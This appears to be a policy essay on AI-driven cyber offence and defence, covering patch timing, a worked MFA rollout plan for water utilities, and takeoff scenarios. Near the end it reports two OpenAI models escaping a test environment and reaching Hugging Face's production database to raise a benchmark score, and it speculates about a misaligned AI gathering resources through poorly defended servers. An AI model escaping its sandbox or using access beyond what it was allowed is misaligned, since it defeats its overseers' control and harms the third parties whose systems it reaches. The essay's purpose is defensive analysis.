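Real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google reported from their own staff's work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. Naam finds that this gap is growing, which would mean that horizons on real work are both shorter than the extrapolated ones and growing more slowly.

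Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how well the target is defended. If a water utility's control system opens with the password "admin", a model with a one-hour horizon can get in, and more skill makes no difference. Against a better-defended target, a modest gain in skill can take a model from always failing to always succeeding. AISI tested three OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, on a simulated network that had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

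The conversion into doublings is still useful as a warning about stale rules. The cyber agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said in June that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). A rule with a three-year lead time should therefore specify the required result, because its drafters can't know which attacks will be easy to carry out when it takes effect.

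### The race between patches and exploits

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), written before AI could do much hacking, modelled which kind of automation would change cybersecurity most. The model multiplies the share of systems still unpatched by the share of flaws that have a working exploit, both of which change after a flaw becomes public.

By their formula, about 52% of flaws have an exploit by day 55, when about 78% of systems are still unpatched. Attackers can therefore exploit about 41% of systems (52% × 78%), which is the peak. Patching then gradually outpaces exploit writing, and 8.5% of systems remain exploitable after a year. These figures cover only flaws that became public before a patch existed, which account for 22% of the patches in their data.

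Slow installation caused most of the exposure. Suppliers usually wrote patches quickly, but half the owners took about 100 days to install one. Exposure therefore barely changed when patches took no time to write, but fell sharply when owners installed them faster. Instant exploits greatly increased exposure.

AI can now write some exploits almost at once. Suppose the installation rate is the same, but a patch and a working exploit both exist on the day a flaw becomes public.

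| Days since disclosure | Exploitable at the 2022 patching speed | Exploitable if owners patch five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 90% |
| 55 | 68% | 15% |

Patching five times as fast removes most of the exposure over two months but very little in the first three days. During those days an exposed system needs some other protection, such as a second login in front of it or a temporary disconnection.

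AI has also become good at writing fixes. Sistany cites research systems that produce a plausible patch for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks. A plausible patch blocks the original attack and passes the existing tests. The benchmarks contain flaws that somebody has already found and described. The supplier still has to check that the patch breaks nothing, adapt it to older versions and get customers to install it.

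This supports Lohn and Jackson's ranking, as does Verizon's finding that organisations fully fixed only about a quarter of KEV-listed flaws in 2025. Sistany concedes that nobody has published a cost breakdown that would settle the matter, and that the argument fails if writing patches is the main expense. AI could also help with installation, for instance by testing an update overnight against a copy of a hospital's systems, but staff would still have to agree to the downtime.

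### Twelve months to get MFA into 1,000 water utilities

Phishing-resistant MFA is a good candidate for a fast rule because it stops phishing, which AI makes more effective. Lohn and Jackson also modelled phishing, and found that an attacker using ordinary messages could do no better than a 28% chance of fooling at least one employee before anyone raised the alarm, by sending 26 messages. With messages as persuasive as targeted ones written by a human, the best chance was 84%, with nine messages. A hardware key blocks the attack even when the message is perfectly convincing, because it checks the address of the site asking for the login.

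Suppose a regulator wants such keys in use at water utilities within a year. The plan rests on these invented assumptions:

- There are 1,000 utilities, each with 50 accounts that can log in over the internet.
- The regulator already has the legal power to set security rules.
- 700 utilities use remote-access products that can refuse any login without a key. Another 200 need an engineer to reconfigure their systems, and 100 have equipment so old that it needs a separate gateway to check the key.
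- Two keys per account cost $3 million in total, the engineers $4 million and the gateways $10 million. The $17 million is available on the first day.
- The goal is 900 utilities where no account reachable from the internet opens without a key.

| Months | Step | Failure check | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Order the keys and gateways; have every utility list its remote logins | Scan for login pages missing from the lists | If over 10% are missing, send engineers to make the lists |
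| 1 | Issue an order: accounts that control equipment by month 6, all others by month 11 | Each utility names a responsible manager within two weeks | Call the chief executive |
| 2–4 | Try the keys at 50 utilities of all three kinds | Count staff who lock themselves out | Above 2%, pause and fix the setup |
| 4–11 | Suppliers start refusing logins without a key, in batches, riskiest accounts first | Suppliers' records show which accounts still open without one | Send help, then end the utility's extension |
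| 3–11 | Engineers reconfigure systems and install gateways | Count gateways in use, not gateways delivered | Cut off remote access until the gateway works |
| 11–12 | Inspect 60 utilities at random, using a fake login page and a call to the help desk | 12 or more utilities fail | Reject the 90% figure and keep paying the engineers |

The money comes first because federal agencies missed their logging deadlines without it. The suppliers do most of the enforcement, as GitHub did. The order gives reluctant managers a reason to accept the disruption. Operators also need a spare key in a safe and a way to run the pumps on site, so that a lost key can't interrupt the water supply.

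The call to the help desk tests whether an attacker could get around strong logins by pretending to be an employee who has lost a key, which is a common trick. The threshold is 12 failures because, if exactly 90% of utilities comply, a sample of 60 contains six failures on average and 12 or more only about 1.5% of the time.

From about month 6, insurers could support the plan by asking for the login server's records at renewal. If renewals are spread evenly, half of the insured utilities would be asked for them by month 12. Starting earlier would mostly penalise utilities that happened to renew before the keys arrived. Product law and liability are too slow for a one-year plan.

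Suppose that by month 12 the work is complete at 95% of the 700 easy utilities, 80% of the 200 that need an engineer and 40% of the 100 that need a gateway. That makes 665 + 160 + 40 = 865, which is 35 short of 900. Getting 75 gateways working instead of 40 would close the gap, so the regulator should order the gateways in the first week, even though only a tenth of the utilities need them.

The suppliers' timetable is the assumption most likely to fail. Azure's rule took about seven months, but GitHub's took nearly two years. The regulator should ask the suppliers how long they need before it announces a date. If they need longer, it is still worth keeping the month 6 deadline for accounts that control equipment, because misuse of those accounts can do the most harm.

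### Does faster hardening matter?

The strongest argument for adopting security measures quickly concerns models that are good at hacking but not the best. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download. Kimi K3 fully compromised a weakly defended simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, against six or seven for the strongest closed models. On a separate set of 41 exploitation tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also notes that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Logging and EDR should therefore catch some of them, if someone reads the alerts.

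According to AISI, open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten in earlier tests. Organisations therefore have roughly that long between the first demonstration of a new attack skill and the point when criminals can run a model with that skill privately and remove its safeguards. Patching orders and a few platform rules can take effect in that time. A twelve-month MFA plan that starts on the day of the demonstration finishes five to eight months too late, so defenders have to start it before the skill is demonstrated.

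A misaligned AI, one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, would need computers to run on, and money or accounts to obtain them. Poorly defended servers and reused passwords are the easiest source. Fixing these weaknesses would force it to attack better-defended targets, where it would have more chances to fail and trigger an alarm. That could give people time to shut it down, but nobody has measured how much.

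Sceptics can point to AISI's latest result, in which stronger controls didn't stop either Astra model. Sistany describes a case from July 2026 that supports them even more strongly, in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw nobody knew about. They then reached the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in pursuit of a benchmark score. No patching deadline covers an unknown flaw. A system far beyond human skill might find many such flaws, or persuade an employee to let it in.

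These cases weaken the claim that MFA and prompt patching would contain the most capable models, but they don't make basic defences useless. The simulated network was only a test, and AISI cautioned in an earlier post that such evaluations don't show how models will perform against defended, real-world systems. There is good evidence for adopting these defences quickly against criminals using last year's models, but little for doing so against a rogue frontier system. The criminal threat alone seems to justify the cost, since $17 million for 1,000 utilities is $17,000 each.

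The NCSC responded to the Astra result by asking organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Exposing less will probably help for longer, because it also keeps outsiders from reaching flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Takeoffs of weeks, months and years

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far surpassing them. Its starting date matters as much as its length. A three-week takeoff that starts in 2031 leaves over four years for ordinary rules to take effect beforehand, while a slow takeoff may already have begun.

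Forecasters disagree about both. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecast for an AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also expects full automation sooner, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent a runaway acceleration.

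Outsiders can't fully check the estimate behind these forecasts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Models are still weak at some work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

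If a takeoff lasted only weeks, almost no new rule would take effect in time to help. Governments could order emergency patches or disconnections, and platforms could cancel risky credentials in a day, as npm did in May 2026. Beyond that, security would depend on the defences already in place. If such a takeoff began in mid-2027, water utilities following a plan that started today would have protected the accounts that control their equipment but not the rest, and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act would still be months from taking effect.

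A takeoff of several months is long enough for rules that change settings to take effect, especially where a platform enforces them. Regulators would have to use powers they already hold, because passing a new law usually takes longer than that. They could prepare now by drafting the orders, buying keys and gateways, and agreeing with suppliers on how to switch off insecure logins. Each step shortens the delay later and is useful even without a takeoff.

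Several years is enough time for most of the levers to work, including product laws and the replacement of old equipment. The danger then is that organisations will be complying with rules written for weaker attackers. A hardware key or an isolated network should hold up better than a measure that relies on attackers being few or impatient, such as leaving an obscure internal flaw unfixed until the next upgrade.
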